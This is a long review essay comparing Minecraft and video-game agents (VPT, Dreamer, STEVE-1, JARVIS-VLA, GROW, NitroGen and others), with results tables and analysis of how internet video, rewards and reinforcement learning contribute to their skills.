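The DreamerV3 paper describes the agent as learning "from scratch", without human data or curricula. But the 12 rewarded items are arguably a kind of human data. Someone who knew Minecraft wrote down that wood leads to planks, planks to a crafting table, and so on to the diamond. The agent did not have to find out that an iron pickaxe is useful, since it got a point for making one. Ryu and colleagues count DreamerV3 among the agents that depend on a hand-designed reward.

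The DreamerV3 team calls its reward "sparse". *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026), which trains a world-model agent on MineRL's diamond task, calls the milestone reward "shaped", meaning that it includes extra rewards to guide the agent toward the goal. Both descriptions are fair, because there are only twelve rewards in up to 36,000 steps, and eleven of them are for something other than the diamond.

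The hints matter a great deal because discounting is even steeper here than in VPT. With γ = 0.997, a point of reward 24,000 steps away is worth less than 10^-31 of an immediate point, so an agent rewarded only for the diamond would have no practical reason to chop a tree.

*ARM-FM* (2025) also tested this in Craftium, an open-source world of blocks inspired by Minecraft. When the agent was rewarded only for mining a diamond, PPO made negligible progress. With the addition of a reward machine, which tracks the steps of a task and rewards the agent for completing each one, PPO consistently learned the whole sequence from wood to diamond. The algorithm was the same in both conditions, so the extra rewards made the difference, but the result is only suggestive for Minecraft because the setting was easier.

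The same objection applies even more strongly to VPT. Its reward covered everything on DreamerV3's list plus coal and torches, and it rewarded quantities. An iron pickaxe takes three ingots, and VPT's agent earned a reward for each, while DreamerV3 earned a point only for the first and had to learn that it needed two more. So if milestone rewards are human guidance, both agents had them, and they can't explain why only VPT needed video.

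The objection is much stronger against the view that trial and error is enough. Silver and his co-authors imagined abilities emerging from one simple goal in a rich world, such as the squirrel's goal of avoiding hunger. DreamerV3 had a dozen goals in a helpful order. It shows that RL can learn to do each step without human demonstrations, once a person has specified the steps. Human video gave VPT examples of how to do things, but VPT still needed someone to specify what to do.

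### Dreamer 4 practises without touching the game

DeepMind's next agent, Dreamer 4, returned to human recordings. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, presented in September 2025, describes how it learned from 2,541 hours of the contractor play that OpenAI had released. Dreamer 4 sees only the picture and uses the native human interface. It never played the real game during training, a restriction the researchers set because it may be slow or unsafe for a half-trained robot to learn by acting in the physical world.

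In the first of three training phases, the team trained a world model on the recordings, with the players' actions as input. The model has 2 billion parameters and produces a playable imitation of Minecraft at 21 frames a second. A person playing inside it completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall and rowing a boat, compared with 5 of 16 in the best earlier model. But its memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

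Next, the team trained a policy by behavioural cloning, and a reward model alongside it. OpenAI's recordings include data on events such as mining a log, which the team used to mark when players had completed each of 20 small tasks. The reward model learned to recognise those moments.

The third phase was RL inside the world model, which started from recorded situations and continued with predicted ones. The loss is

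L = (1 − α)/|D⁻| · Σ ln π(a|s) − α/|D⁺| · Σ ln π(a|s) + β/N · Σ KL(π ‖ π_prior),

with α = 0.5 and β = 0.3. The first sum runs over D⁻, the imagined moments that turned out worse than the critic expected, and training makes the actions taken there less likely. The second runs over D⁺, the moments that turned out as well as expected or better, and makes those actions more likely. Only the direction of the surprise counts, not its size, so tasks with large rewards don't drown out the others. The third sum, over all N moments, keeps the policy π close to π_prior, a frozen copy of the cloned policy.

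That last term serves the same purpose as VPT's KL penalty, but with the two policies in the opposite order. If RL raises an action's probability from 1 in 10,000 to one half, VPT's penalty is only about 0.69 before weighting, while Dreamer 4's is about 3.9. Dreamer 4's version therefore discourages the agent more strongly from doing things people don't do. The researchers chose this order to keep the policy within reasonable behaviour. It probably also keeps the agent in situations the world model has seen, where the model's predictions are more reliable.

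### What each ingredient added

The team tested each agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which an agent obtained each item. The VPT column is for the early-game model without RL.

| Item | VPT early-game model | Cloning contractor play | Cloning with a written plan | World model, then cloning with a plan | Dreamer 4 (adds RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
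| Log | 84.3 | 71.4 | 97.3 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 63.8 | 93.5 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 33.8 | 86.5 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 8.8 | 53.8 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 3.6 | 26.5 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4.3 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

RL inside the world model helped most with the hardest items. It did not help with logs, which the agent already collected almost every time, but it raised the rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0%. The agent obtained diamonds only with RL, in 7 of 1,000 episodes. With so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.3% and 1.4%.

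The "plan" is a list of 25 steps that the researchers wrote for the test. It begins with mining 10 logs and crafting 20 planks, and it gives the agent its next task until only the diamond remains. It is more explicit human guidance than a reward, because the agent receives it while it plays. It also made a larger difference than RL did. A policy built on the world model made an iron pickaxe in 0.1% of episodes without the plan and in 16.9% with it.

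Pretraining on general internet data also helped, though less than predicting Minecraft video did. Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11.2% of episodes after being taught to play by cloning. A network trained from scratch the same way made one in 0.6%.

In the VPT paper, Baker and colleagues had argued that labelled contractor play is far more useful for training an IDM to label web video than for cloning directly. In the second column of results, though, a policy cloned directly from contractor play, with no plan and no web video, made a wooden pickaxe in a third of episodes, while the VPT model never made one. However, the new policy was given much sharper images and trained only on stretches in which players completed one of the 20 tasks, so it differs from VPT in more than its data.

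The test may also have understated VPT's ability. Baker and colleagues counted an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour-long episode for the original foundation model, while the Dreamer 4 team found that the same kind of model made a table in 1.7% of episodes. The two figures are consistent only if successful episodes averaged about 11 tables each, which seems unlikely. The released model probably played worse in DeepMind's setup than it had in OpenAI's.

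### What "100 times less data" counts

The Dreamer 4 paper claims that its agent beats VPT's offline agent with 100 times less data. That ratio compares Dreamer 4's 2,541 hours with the 270,000 hours of web video that OpenAI collected. OpenAI trained its policy on only about 70,000 of those hours, so the ratio of training data is about 28.

The hours also differed in kind. VPT's web video had no action labels and cost almost nothing, whereas every hour of Dreamer 4's data included the key presses of a paid player. Counting only labelled hours, Dreamer 4 used about 30% more than VPT's 1,962. The claim therefore holds for total footage, though with a smaller ratio, but not for labelled footage, which is scarcer.

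The comparison also leaves out VPT's RL-trained agent, which found diamonds far more often than Dreamer 4 in episodes a sixth as long. Dreamer 4 had no access to the game, so the gap is little evidence of which method is better, but it suggests that practice in the real game still helps a great deal.

Dreamer 4 may eventually need fewer action labels. The team trained versions of the world model on all the video, with the players' actions labelled for only part of it. Labels for 100 hours gave at least 85% of the benefit of labelling everything, measured by how closely the predicted pictures matched the real ones. Baker and colleagues had found a similar threshold of about 100 hours for their IDM. Labels from Minecraft's ordinary world also improved predictions in the Nether and the End, which appeared only in unlabelled video. These tests measured only prediction, and no agent learned to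 play from the partly labelled versions.

### Which reading Dreamer supports

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes Dreamer 4's recipe as similar in spirit to that of language models, because both pretrain on a large and varied dataset and then apply RL to synthetic experience. In a language model, one network is both the policy and the world model. The similarity supports the view that the two routes have merged, though Dreamer 4 joins them differently from VPT. Pretraining gave both agents a starting policy, but it also gave Dreamer 4's agent a world model to practise in.

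Someone on Silver and Sutton's side could also claim Dreamer. Both Dreamer papers trace the idea of learning from a model of the world partly to Dyna, an architecture that Sutton described in 1991, and DreamerV3 in particular learned everything from its own experience. But it still depended on a kind of self-supervised prediction. When the team blocked one source of learning at a time from shaping the world model's codes, across 14 tasks, they found that performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct what the agent saw, and much less on learning to predict rewards. Supporters of pretraining could reasonably say that the agent was doing its own pretraining as it played.

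The results fit least well with the claim that internet-scale video is necessary, because DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 both found diamonds without any Minecraft video from the web. Dreamer 4 also counts against the view that little has changed since AlphaGo, because it had to learn its simulator from recordings, while AlphaGo practised in a perfect simulator of Go.

### Agents of 2026, and a test that would settle it

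The most informative successor is Mirror, by Ryu and colleagues. They trained one version that learned from contractors' key presses and another with no action labels or rewards. The second version's video model still learned from 2,946 hours of contractor footage, but its IDM started from random weights. The agent presses the keys that the IDM guesses and learns from what happens, whether or not it matches what the video model predicted.

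This means the agent has to find only a single missing action by chance, instead of the whole sequence. When it reaches a step it can't do yet, the video model keeps generating the same next picture, and random variation in the agent's actions eventually produces the right action. After 140 hours of play through the native human interface, Mirror made a stone pickaxe in 72.7% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 15.6%. DreamerV3, after the same amount of play with its rewards and easier controls, made an iron pickaxe in 1.7%. Mirror kept a large lead when it was run with DreamerV3's shorter episodes.

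Mirror therefore used human video without rewards, while DreamerV3 used rewards without human video. Mirror's result is strong evidence that video reduces the practice an agent needs, but not that video is necessary. This version of Mirror never found a diamond. The researchers suggest that a clumsy agent ends up in situations that human players rarely film, where the video model has little data to draw on. Another 2026 agent, Pantograph's Pan-4B, relies more on human data. Ryu and colleagues report that it learned from 500,000 hours of internet video and then from 2,000 hours of labelled play.

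No 2026 agent was trained in a way that would test VPT's claim. The test would train an agent like DreamerV3 from random weights, without human recordings. The agent would see only the screen image, use a mouse and keyboard, craft through the menus and break blocks at normal speed. It would still get milestone rewards, since both VPT and DreamerV3 used them. The test would need several runs, each with as much practice as VPT's agent had, which was 233,000 hours of play. At DreamerV3's pace, each run would take about 1,500 days on one A100. VPT's foundation model took 6,480 GPU-days on older GPUs, so a large laboratory could run the test.

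If that agent reached iron and diamonds, human video would reduce the practice needed but not be necessary. If every run stalled at the first log, VPT's claim would hold against a much stronger algorithm than the one OpenAI tried. A smaller experiment would start from DreamerV3's public code and remove one simplification at a time, restoring normal block breaking and the crafting menus in separate sets of runs. That would show which part of the human interface makes learning from scratch so hard.

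## Whether internet data can supply goals as well as skills

Dreamer's agents needed less human video than VPT, or none, but people still listed the steps to getting a diamond for them, as OpenAI had done in VPT's reward. A user can type almost any request to a language model but can't simply ask VPT's foundation model to do something.

If internet data could supply an agent's goals as well as its skills, agent training would have adopted much more of the method used to train language models. To pursue a given goal, an agent has to understand the request, work out the steps and recognise when it has finished. Since 2022, researchers have tried to get all three abilities from internet data, with uneven success.

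### Steering VPT with captions

People who film themselves playing Minecraft often announce what they are about to do. Baker and colleagues wanted to use this commentary to make VPT steerable without designing a reward for each task.

About 17,000 hours of VPT's video came with closed captions. The team cut this footage into 30-second clips and gave every frame in a clip the same text, which combined the clip's captions with the lines just before and after them. An OpenAI model converted the text into a list of 4,096 numbers. A small added network processed the list, and the policy combined the result with visual information from each frame. The team then trained the 248-million-parameter model further on this footage by behavioural cloning, without any reward.

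Video PreTraining tested seven instructions, such as "I'm going to collect seeds", in 1,000 five-minute episodes each. Agents told to explore or to find water travelled significantly farther from their starting point than agents given most other instructions. Those told to collect seeds, chop wood or collect dirt gathered more of that item.

The captions had no clear effect on harder or rarer activities. The team could not get the agent to pick flowers or hunt animals. They also watched videos of agents told to make a house and were not convinced that the agents were any closer to building one. In another test, they opened a crafting window, supplied materials and named an item to make. The agent mostly made whatever players usually make next. When asked for a wooden pickaxe while it had the materials for a stone one, it often made the stone one. Baker and colleagues concluded that the steering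 was too weak to be useful in practice.

The training objective probably explains part of this weakness. Once a player has started hitting a tree, the last few frames predict the next key press very well, so a policy that ignores the caption loses little accuracy. Captions also often describe something other than what the player is doing, a problem that affected MineCLIP too.

### Tasks that no program can score

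Chatbots learn to follow instructions partly from human feedback, and the 2022 MineRL BASALT contest tried to do the same for VPT. It set four tasks, each with a short written description and no reward: find a cave, build a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen two animals of the same kind in a village, and build a house that matches the village's style. OpenAI helped provide over 600 hours of human demonstrations and a baseline agent, a VPT model fine-tuned on those demonstrations by behavioural cloning.

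Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the better one. The organisers converted 3,049 of these judgements into scores with TrueSkill, a system that estimates players' skill from the results of their matches. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* reports these averages over the four tasks:

| Entry | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
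| Two expert players | None | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | Fine-tuned VPT for moving around, image detectors, hand-written scripts | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | Finds a similar moment in the demonstrations and copies the player's actions | 0.13 |
| voggite (third) | Behavioural cloning that gives more weight to rare actions, with some hand-written rules | 0.06 |
| Baseline | VPT fine-tuned by behavioural cloning | −0.32 |
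| KAIROS | Imitation plus RL on a reward learned from people's preferences | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation, then a reward learned from preferences | −0.38 |
| Random agent | Random actions | −1.35 |

The best entry was closer to the baseline than to the weaker of the two human players. It also depended heavily on people's knowledge of the tasks. GoUp's team labelled thousands of images to train detectors for caves, animals and flat ground, and wrote fixed sequences of actions for building the pillars, walls and doors of a house. VPT gave the agent the ability to walk around the world, and programmers specified most of what it should do when it arrived somewhere.

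UniTeam instead used VPT to find demonstrations that resembled the agent's current situation. The VPT network turned each short stretch of demonstrated play into a list of numbers, and did the same with the agent's situation. The agent copied the player's actions from the closest match, and searched again after 128 steps or when the two situations had drifted too far apart. This method needed no plan or reward, but the agent could only do what someone had already demonstrated.

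KAIROS and KABasalt used the methods closest to how companies train chatbots, and both scored slightly below the baseline. This is weak evidence against learning from human preferences, because the organisers retrained the finalists' agents for at most four days on a single older graphics processor, with at most ten hours of human feedback. KABasalt's team also spent much of its effort making VPT work with existing RL software. Both teams still won research prizes for their ideas.

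Pretraining made a visible difference. The organisers write that every 2022 entry could navigate the world, and that the entries differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. Human judges called 27% to 44% of comparisons a draw, depending on the task, down from 80% in 2021, though the organisers had also changed where they recruited judges.

### STEVE-1 joins the two 2022 projects

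*MineDojo* had suggested combining VPT's policy with MineCLIP's reward. *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) combined the two models, but used MineCLIP to specify the agent's goal rather than to reward it. The agent received its goal as the list of numbers that MineCLIP produces for 16 frames of play.

They trained it on about 750 hours of play with recorded actions, mostly by OpenAI's contractors and partly by VPT's own agents. For each recording, the program picked moments at random and treated each one as a goal that the player had been trying to reach. Suppose a player walks to a hillside and is digging dirt 12 seconds later. MineCLIP describes the digging scene, and the program attaches that description to all the frames leading up to it. This technique is called hindsight relabelling. The policy then learns by behavioural cloning to predict each action from the frames so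 far and the goal:

L = −log p(a_t | o_1, …, o_t, z_1, …, z_t),

where z_1 to z_t are the goals attached to the frames o_1 to o_t.

These labels avoid a weakness of VPT's captions, because a hindsight goal always describes something the player reached. The method also avoids the staring problem that affected agents trained on MineCLIP's reward, because the agent learns to copy actions that led to a scene and is not rewarded for a high score.

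A person still needs a way to state the goal in words, so the researchers trained a second, small model that takes MineCLIP's numbers for a sentence and produces numbers for a matching video clip. They started with only 2,000 written instructions, each paired with a clip shorter than a second, for a total of less than half an hour of play. They then expanded this set using MineCLIP and 8,000 instructions from OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

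Even with good labels, the policy often ignored its goal and played as it usually would. To correct this, the team sometimes hid the goal during training, so that the same network could also predict what a player would do with no goal. When the agent plays, it combines the two predictions:

score = (1 + λ) · f(with goal) − λ · f(without goal),

where f is the network's score for an action before it converts scores into probabilities, and λ sets how much the goal counts. Suppose that "walk forward" scores 3 with the goal and 3.5 without it, while "attack" scores 2 with the goal and 1 without. At λ = 0 the agent is about 2.7 times as likely to walk as to attack. At λ = 5 the scores become 0.5 for walking and 7 for attacking, so the agent almost always attacks. The correction favours actions that the goal makes more likely, even if they are not common in ordinary play. With it, the agent collected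 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as without it.

STEVE-1 collected 3.3 times as much dirt, 4.4 times as much wood and 8.1 times as many seeds as the caption-steered VPT had, in episodes half as long. The researchers report that it reliably completed 12 of 13 early-game tasks, including two that take more than one step, building a tower and crafting planks. It almost never managed these two when given only the final goal. When a person split each task into two instructions, it built a tower 50% of the time after first being asked for dirt, and crafted planks 70% of the time after first being asked for logs.

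Wording made a large difference too. The agent collected an average of 9.2 blocks when told "get dirt" and 26.7 when given a longer instruction that repeated the request in several ways. This suggests that the agent responded more to how closely a sentence resembled its training material than to what the person wanted, a problem familiar to users of image generators.

The fine-tuning cost $60 in computing, about 1% of the compute used for pretraining. It did not use RL, but earlier RL may have contributed to the agent's skills. Lifshitz and colleagues compared versions of the agent that started from random weights, VPT's foundation model, its early-game model and a VPT model that OpenAI had already trained with RL. The version that started from the RL-trained model generally did best, while the one that started from random weights could not find and chop down trees.

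In STEVE-1, internet video supplied most of the motor skill, through VPT, and a link between words and scenes, through MineCLIP. It did not supply plans or a way of judging success. STEVE-1's improvement over the caption-conditioned version of VPT also came partly from recordings of paid players, who produced about 70% of the fine-tuning data.

### Plans from a language model

Language models are a more direct source of plans, because people have written a great deal about how to play Minecraft. In 2023, Guanzhi Wang, Linxi Fan and colleagues introduced Voyager, an agent that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to play the game by writing code. Six of Voyager's eight authors had worked on MineDojo.

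GPT-4 writes a short program for the next task, the program runs in the game, and GPT-4 revises it if something goes wrong. The agent keeps the programs that work and can use them again. It improves by trial and error, but the network's weights never change, so this is not RL in the usual sense. The internet text that GPT-4 learned from supplies the plans and much of the knowledge of the game, including which materials a tool needs.

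Software, however, supplies the motor skill. A program can use ready-made commands to walk to a place or craft an item, so GPT-4 never has to hold a mouse button for 60 frames or drag a plank into a slot. *HiSTEVE 1.0* points out that many planning agents depend on such interfaces, which most games do not have. Voyager's progress through the technology tree therefore can't be compared with VPT's. It shows that a language model can choose what to do next, but not whether its knowledge would help an agent that must use the mouse and keyboard.

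### Teaching a vision-language model to use the keyboard

In a vision-language-action model, the language model controls the agent directly. It is first trained on web data to understand pictures and text, then trained to output actions. *JARVIS-VLA* starts from Qwen2-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It reassigns the model's 51 least-used tokens to mouse movements and key presses, so the model chooses an action the same way it chooses the next word.

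Before training the model to play, the team taught it about Minecraft in two stages. It first learned from about 277,000 text items about the game. It then learned to describe and answer questions about 35,000 Minecraft scenes, and to locate objects in pictures using about 404,000 examples. After these stages, it learned to play by imitation, mainly from OpenAI's contractor recordings, along with some YouTube footage, the play of earlier agents and generated examples of crafting. The team used no reinforcement learning.

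The table gives average success rates in percent. The researchers fine-tuned all three versions of Qwen2-VL on more than 100 recordings for each test task.

| Agent | Mining | Killing | Crafting | Smelting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, behavioural cloning only | 33 | 44 | 41 | 5 |
| STEVE-1 | 54 | 38 | 57 | 33 |
| Qwen2-VL, test-task recordings only | 79 | 84 | 60 | 7 |
| Qwen2-VL, general imitation first | 75 | 86 | 65 | 29 |
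| JARVIS-VLA | 88 | 95 | 77 | 70 |

JARVIS-VLA trained on text and pictures of Minecraft before learning to imitate recorded play. This helped most with smelting, where success rose from 29% to 70%, even though the model used only about a fifth as much recorded play as the version that went straight to imitation. Text and pictures can therefore replace some of the action data an agent would otherwise need.

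The gap between these models and VPT is harder to interpret. VPT takes no instructions, so its rates reflect how often it happened to do what the test required. VPT and STEVE-1 also ran in their default configurations, whereas the Qwen2-VL versions had been trained on examples of people performing the test tasks. The newer models also take higher-resolution images as input, which the researchers credit for much of the improvement in crafting, because using menus requires precise aim.

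The same agent did far worse on a broader test. In *GROW*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested it on more than 800 short tasks from a standard collection. It succeeded in 30.0% of those that involve finding and mining blocks, 25.1% of those that use crafting or smelting menus, and 18.5% of fights. The rates of 70% to 95% were measured after it had practised from recordings of the same tasks, so these lower rates are a better guide to how well it would follow an arbitrary instruction.

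### Practice on eight tasks

Wu and colleagues also started from Qwen2-VL, taught it Minecraft facts and trained it to imitate play recorded by OpenAI's contractors. A program added instructions to these recordings by looking for changes in the game's records. If an iron ore appeared in the player's inventory, for example, the program labelled the preceding stretch "mine iron ore". The game's records thus supplied goals for old recordings, much as MineCLIP had for STEVE-1.

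The team then added RL on just eight tasks, including mining diorite, smelting gold and killing skeletons. A program checked the game to see whether the agent had succeeded and gave a reward of 1 or 0. For each task, the agent played several copies of the game in parallel. If run i succeeded after H_i steps, the reward for its step t was

r_(i,t) = γ^(H_i − t), with γ = 0.995,

and every step of a failed run got 0. The algorithm subtracts the average reward of all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation. It then makes actions with above-average results more likely and the others less likely.

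If half the runs succeed and every run takes 200 steps, the last step of a successful run gets 1, its first step gets about 0.37, and the average over all the runs is about 0.32. Training encourages every step of the successful runs, because they are all above average. If all the runs succeed, the average rises to about 0.63 and training discourages their early steps. Once the agent can do the task reliably, training therefore mainly pushes it to finish faster. GROW needed 128 steps on average for mining tasks, compared with 263 for the quickest earlier agent.

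RL raised success on the practised tasks from 35% to 90% for mining, 10% to 92.5% for menus and 45% to 85% for combat. On the hundreds of tasks that the agent had not practised, success rose from 41.9% to 59.2% for mining, 21.3% to 68.2% for menus and 19.8% to 47.5% for combat. MineDojo's agents had little success with new goals without more training. The comparison suggests that the newer agent already understood most instructions and that RL made it better at carrying them out, for example by keeping its aim steady and finding a target that had left the screen.

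This result suggests that the reward problem matters less than VPT made it appear. VPT needed a detailed list of rewards to reach one goal, while eight simple checks improved GROW's agent across hundreds of short tasks. However, almost all of those tasks involve mining, killing, crafting or smelting, like the eight it practised, so the result provides little evidence about other kinds of goals.

Wu and colleagues compared agents on all the tasks, and these average success rates in percent are among the most recent ones that put VPT and its successors on a single scale:

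| Agent | RL in its final training | Mining | Menus | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | No | 6.0 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| STEVE-1 | No | 8.0 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| JARVIS-VLA | No | 30.0 | 25.1 | 18.5 |
| GROW | Yes, on eight tasks | 59.6 | 68.4 | 49.0 |

These rates measure short tasks that start from a prepared scene, so they don't show whether an agent could collect a diamond starting with an empty inventory. They also vary widely between tasks, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points for GROW on mining, and many tasks had as few as three test episodes.

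### Long tasks need a planner and a judge

Practice on short tasks does not by itself produce an agent that can finish long ones. *HiSTEVE 1.0* tested this by adding parts to its agent one at a time. RL raised the success rate on a set of 20 short tasks from 65.1% to 80.7%, but success on LongBench, a set of 14 long tasks, stayed at 14.3%.

The agent did better on long tasks once it had a full planning system. GPT-4o chooses the next small task based on the goal, recent images and a record of what the agent has achieved, and the action model carries it out with mouse and keyboard. When the agent finishes a task or runs out of time, the system checks the result and either moves on, tries to recover or makes a new plan. The full system had a 25.0% success rate on LongBench, compared with 10.7% for a version that used the same action model but returned control to the planner at fixed intervals.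 The agent can also craft an iron pickaxe from nothing.

Dreamer 4's agent had followed a list of 25 steps that its researchers wrote. GPT-4o works out the order itself, so here text from the internet supplies much of the plan. But it can choose only from types of small task that the researchers defined, and they also specified when each type applies and how to recognise success. The system still failed at three quarters of the long tasks.

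HiSTEVE's agent scored 85.0% on the short tasks, but that test had 20 tasks with three attempts each, so the score can't be compared with GROW's rates. On OpenHA, a broader test, the agent averaged 37.4%, which the HiSTEVE paper calls state-of-the-art. GROW's three rates average 59.0%. The two evaluations may not be identical, but they use the same three categories and give almost the same scores for JARVIS-VLA (31.0%, 25.3% and 18.3% in one, and 30.0%, 25.1% and 18.5% in the other). The HiSTEVE paper does not compare its agent with GROW, so its claim to the best result looks doubtful.

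Across these agents, internet data has changed its role:

| Agent | Source of motor skill | What internet data adds to the goal | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT with captions | Web video | A weak response to instructions | No |
| STEVE-1 | Web video, then recorded play | A link between words and scenes | Only in some starting weights |
| Voyager | Software commands | Plans and knowledge of the game | No |
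| JARVIS-VLA | Mostly recorded play | Understanding of instructions | No |
| GROW | Recorded play, then practice | Understanding of instructions | Yes |
| HiSTEVE | Imitation, then practice | Understanding and plans | Yes |

VPT used the web mainly to learn how to move, while the newer agents use it mainly to understand what people want. The newer agents get most of their movement skill from recordings of paid players, which VPT's team had thought too scarce to train a policy on directly. This shift fits Shunyu Yao's view that the missing prior would come from language, although the language model still had to learn the controls from people playing the game.

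Internet data has contributed least to judging success. HiSTEVE tested whether general models could tell from a few frames that a small task was complete, using 4,674 examples split evenly between finished and unfinished. Two versions of the open model Qwen3.5 did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and GPT-5.5 78.0%. HiSTEVE's own much smaller detector, trained on labelled recordings of human play, reached 86.3%.

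An accuracy of 78% may be enough to help a planner, which can check again a few seconds later, but it is riskier as a reward. GPT-5.5 misclassified 20.1% of the unfinished tasks as complete, and an agent practising for thousands of episodes could learn to produce those situations, just as MineCLIP's agents learned to stare. HiSTEVE considered scoring practice runs with a vision-language model but chose the game's own data because of cost and efficiency.

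That option exists for mining, crafting and killing, which the game records, but not for making a beautiful waterfall or building a house in the style of the village, which people had to judge in 2022.

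## Whether the method works outside Minecraft

Baker and colleagues expected VPT's method to work in any field where people have posted plenty of free video, and they were especially hopeful about computer use. For the method to work in a new field, a model must work out from a video what people did, and the agent must be able to do the same things. Other games and desktop software meet both conditions fairly well. Robots have different bodies from the people in the videos, so they don't meet the second condition.

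### One inverse dynamics model for many games

VPT's IDM was trained only on Minecraft. *Pixels to Play* (Yue, Green and colleagues, 2025), from the company Player2, trained a single policy on many simple games, mostly old MS-DOS titles and user-made games on Roblox. Paid players supplied labelled recordings, and an IDM labelled public videos.

To measure how much the public videos helped, the team trained one policy on all its labelled play, one on 10% of it, and one on the same 10% plus public video labelled by the IDM. They tested each on labelled play held back from training. The policy trained on 10% alone had a perplexity of 1.40, and adding the video lowered it to 1.08, where 1 is perfect prediction. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the two policies typically gave the player's actual choice a probability of about 71% and 93%. The policy trained on all the labelled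 play did better still. The paper does not state whether the IDM was trained on only 10% of the labels. If it was trained on all of them, part of the gain came from labelled play that the policy trained on 10% alone never had.

An early version of the policy predicted actions well but played badly. People hold keys down for many frames, and the policy could see its own earlier actions, so it predicted well by repeating the last one. The team had to hide past actions from it. Yue and colleagues judged the final policy by watching it play and put it at the level of a novice. They report no success rates.

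Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *D2E*, tested the IDM itself more thoroughly. Fourteen people recorded 335 hours of play in 31 games and applications, and the team trained one IDM on many games for about $800 of computing. It then labelled 1,055 hours of YouTube video from 20 games. VPT's IDM gave an answer for every frame, including "nothing". This one predicts the next key press or mouse movement and the time at which it happens, so it spends no effort on idle stretches. It estimates

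P(a_t | o_1, …, o_min(t+τ, T), a_1, …, a_(t−1)),

where o and a are the screen images and actions, T is the end of the recording, and τ is how far ahead the model can look. With τ = 0, keyboard accuracy averaged 38.6% over six games. With a tenth of a second of later video it was 73.0%. This supports Baker and colleagues' case for letting an IDM see later frames.

On those six games, all in its training data, the shared IDM beat models trained on each game alone. For example, keyboard accuracy rose from 53.5% to 61.0% in Minecraft and from 28.8% to 86.4% in the shooter Brotato. A harder test used two games that the shared model had never seen. The table gives keyboard accuracy in percent.

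| Model | Battlefield 6 | Ogu and the Secret Forest |
|---|---|---|
| IDM for that game alone | 62.4 | 11.7 |
| Shared IDM, no data from the game | 47.8 | 27.8 |
| Shared IDM, given a short labelled sample as input | 52.6 | 28.0 |
| Shared IDM, fine-tuned on the game | 58.6 | 26.9 |

The paper's text gives the shared model's score on Battlefield 6 as 63%, which would match the single-game model, but the paper's table shows no keyboard score that high for it. The shared model's score for vertical mouse movement was 63.2, so the 63% may come from the wrong column. The short sample also helped because players set their own mouse sensitivity. It reduced the error in the model's mouse movements from a factor of more than three to within about 7%.

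A single IDM can learn many games, but it labels an unfamiliar game poorly. In Ogu, it got nearly three quarters of the keyboard events wrong.

### Reading the controller from the screen

Some players show an on-screen controller in a corner of their videos, with buttons that light up when pressed, so researchers can read the actions instead of inferring them. For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected 71,000 hours of such footage from 818 creators. The team included Linxi Fan and Guanzhi Wang, who had worked on MineDojo and Voyager.

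The team's program found the on-screen controller by comparing frames with about 300 templates, and a network then identified the buttons pressed and the stick positions. To train this network, the team drew controllers with known settings onto game images, producing 8 million labelled frames without human labelling. On recordings from six games for which the true inputs were known, the network identified 96% of buttons correctly and had an R² of 0.84 for the sticks. As in VPT, a policy trained on the raw footage did nothing too often, so the team kept only stretches in which the player acted in at least half of the frames. This left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. They also masked the controller in the training videos so that the policy couldn't copy the actions from it.

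The policy, trained by behavioural cloning, looks at one frame and chooses the next 16 actions. Magne and colleagues gave it five attempts at each of 30 tasks in ten commercial games, and it completed a fair number without further training. It played under easier conditions than a person, though, because the test software paused the game while the policy chose its actions.

To test transfer to a new game, the team also left one game out of the training data, fine-tuned the policy on recordings of that game, and compared it with an identical network trained from scratch on the same recordings. Pretraining raised the task-completion rate by 10% on average across different amounts of data. With only 30 hours of recordings, the gain reached 52% on some kinds of task. Both figures are relative, so a 10% gain would raise a success rate from 50% to 55%.

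NitroGen's gain is modest compared with VPT's in Minecraft, where a network without VPT's pretraining did far worse after the same fine-tuning. VPT's pretraining and testing both used Minecraft, while NitroGen's tests used two held-out games, so NitroGen's gain measures something closer to general skill at games. On average, its pretraining saved a policy only a little of the work of learning a new game.

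### What average accuracy hides

The accuracy figures for all these IDMs average over keys that players use at very different rates. Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Keys*, a study from NVIDIA, examined what this conceals. Suppose a player brakes in 20 out of 1,000 frames. An IDM that never predicts braking is right in 98% of frames. So is one that finds 10 of the 20 and wrongly reports braking in 10 other frames, although its labels are much more useful. The researchers therefore scored each key separately with

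F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the presses that the model found, FP the ones it invented and FN the ones it missed. The first model scores 0 and the second 0.5.

In the racing game Trackmania, players press "forward" about four times as often as "left" or "right". The team's best IDM had 93.8% accuracy, but its F1 averaged 0.79 over the five keys, with 0.92 for forward, 0.69 for the brake and 0.62 for the key that restarts the race. An IDM trained the same way on Cyberpunk 2077, a first-person action game, had 91.1% accuracy but an average F1 of 0.62.

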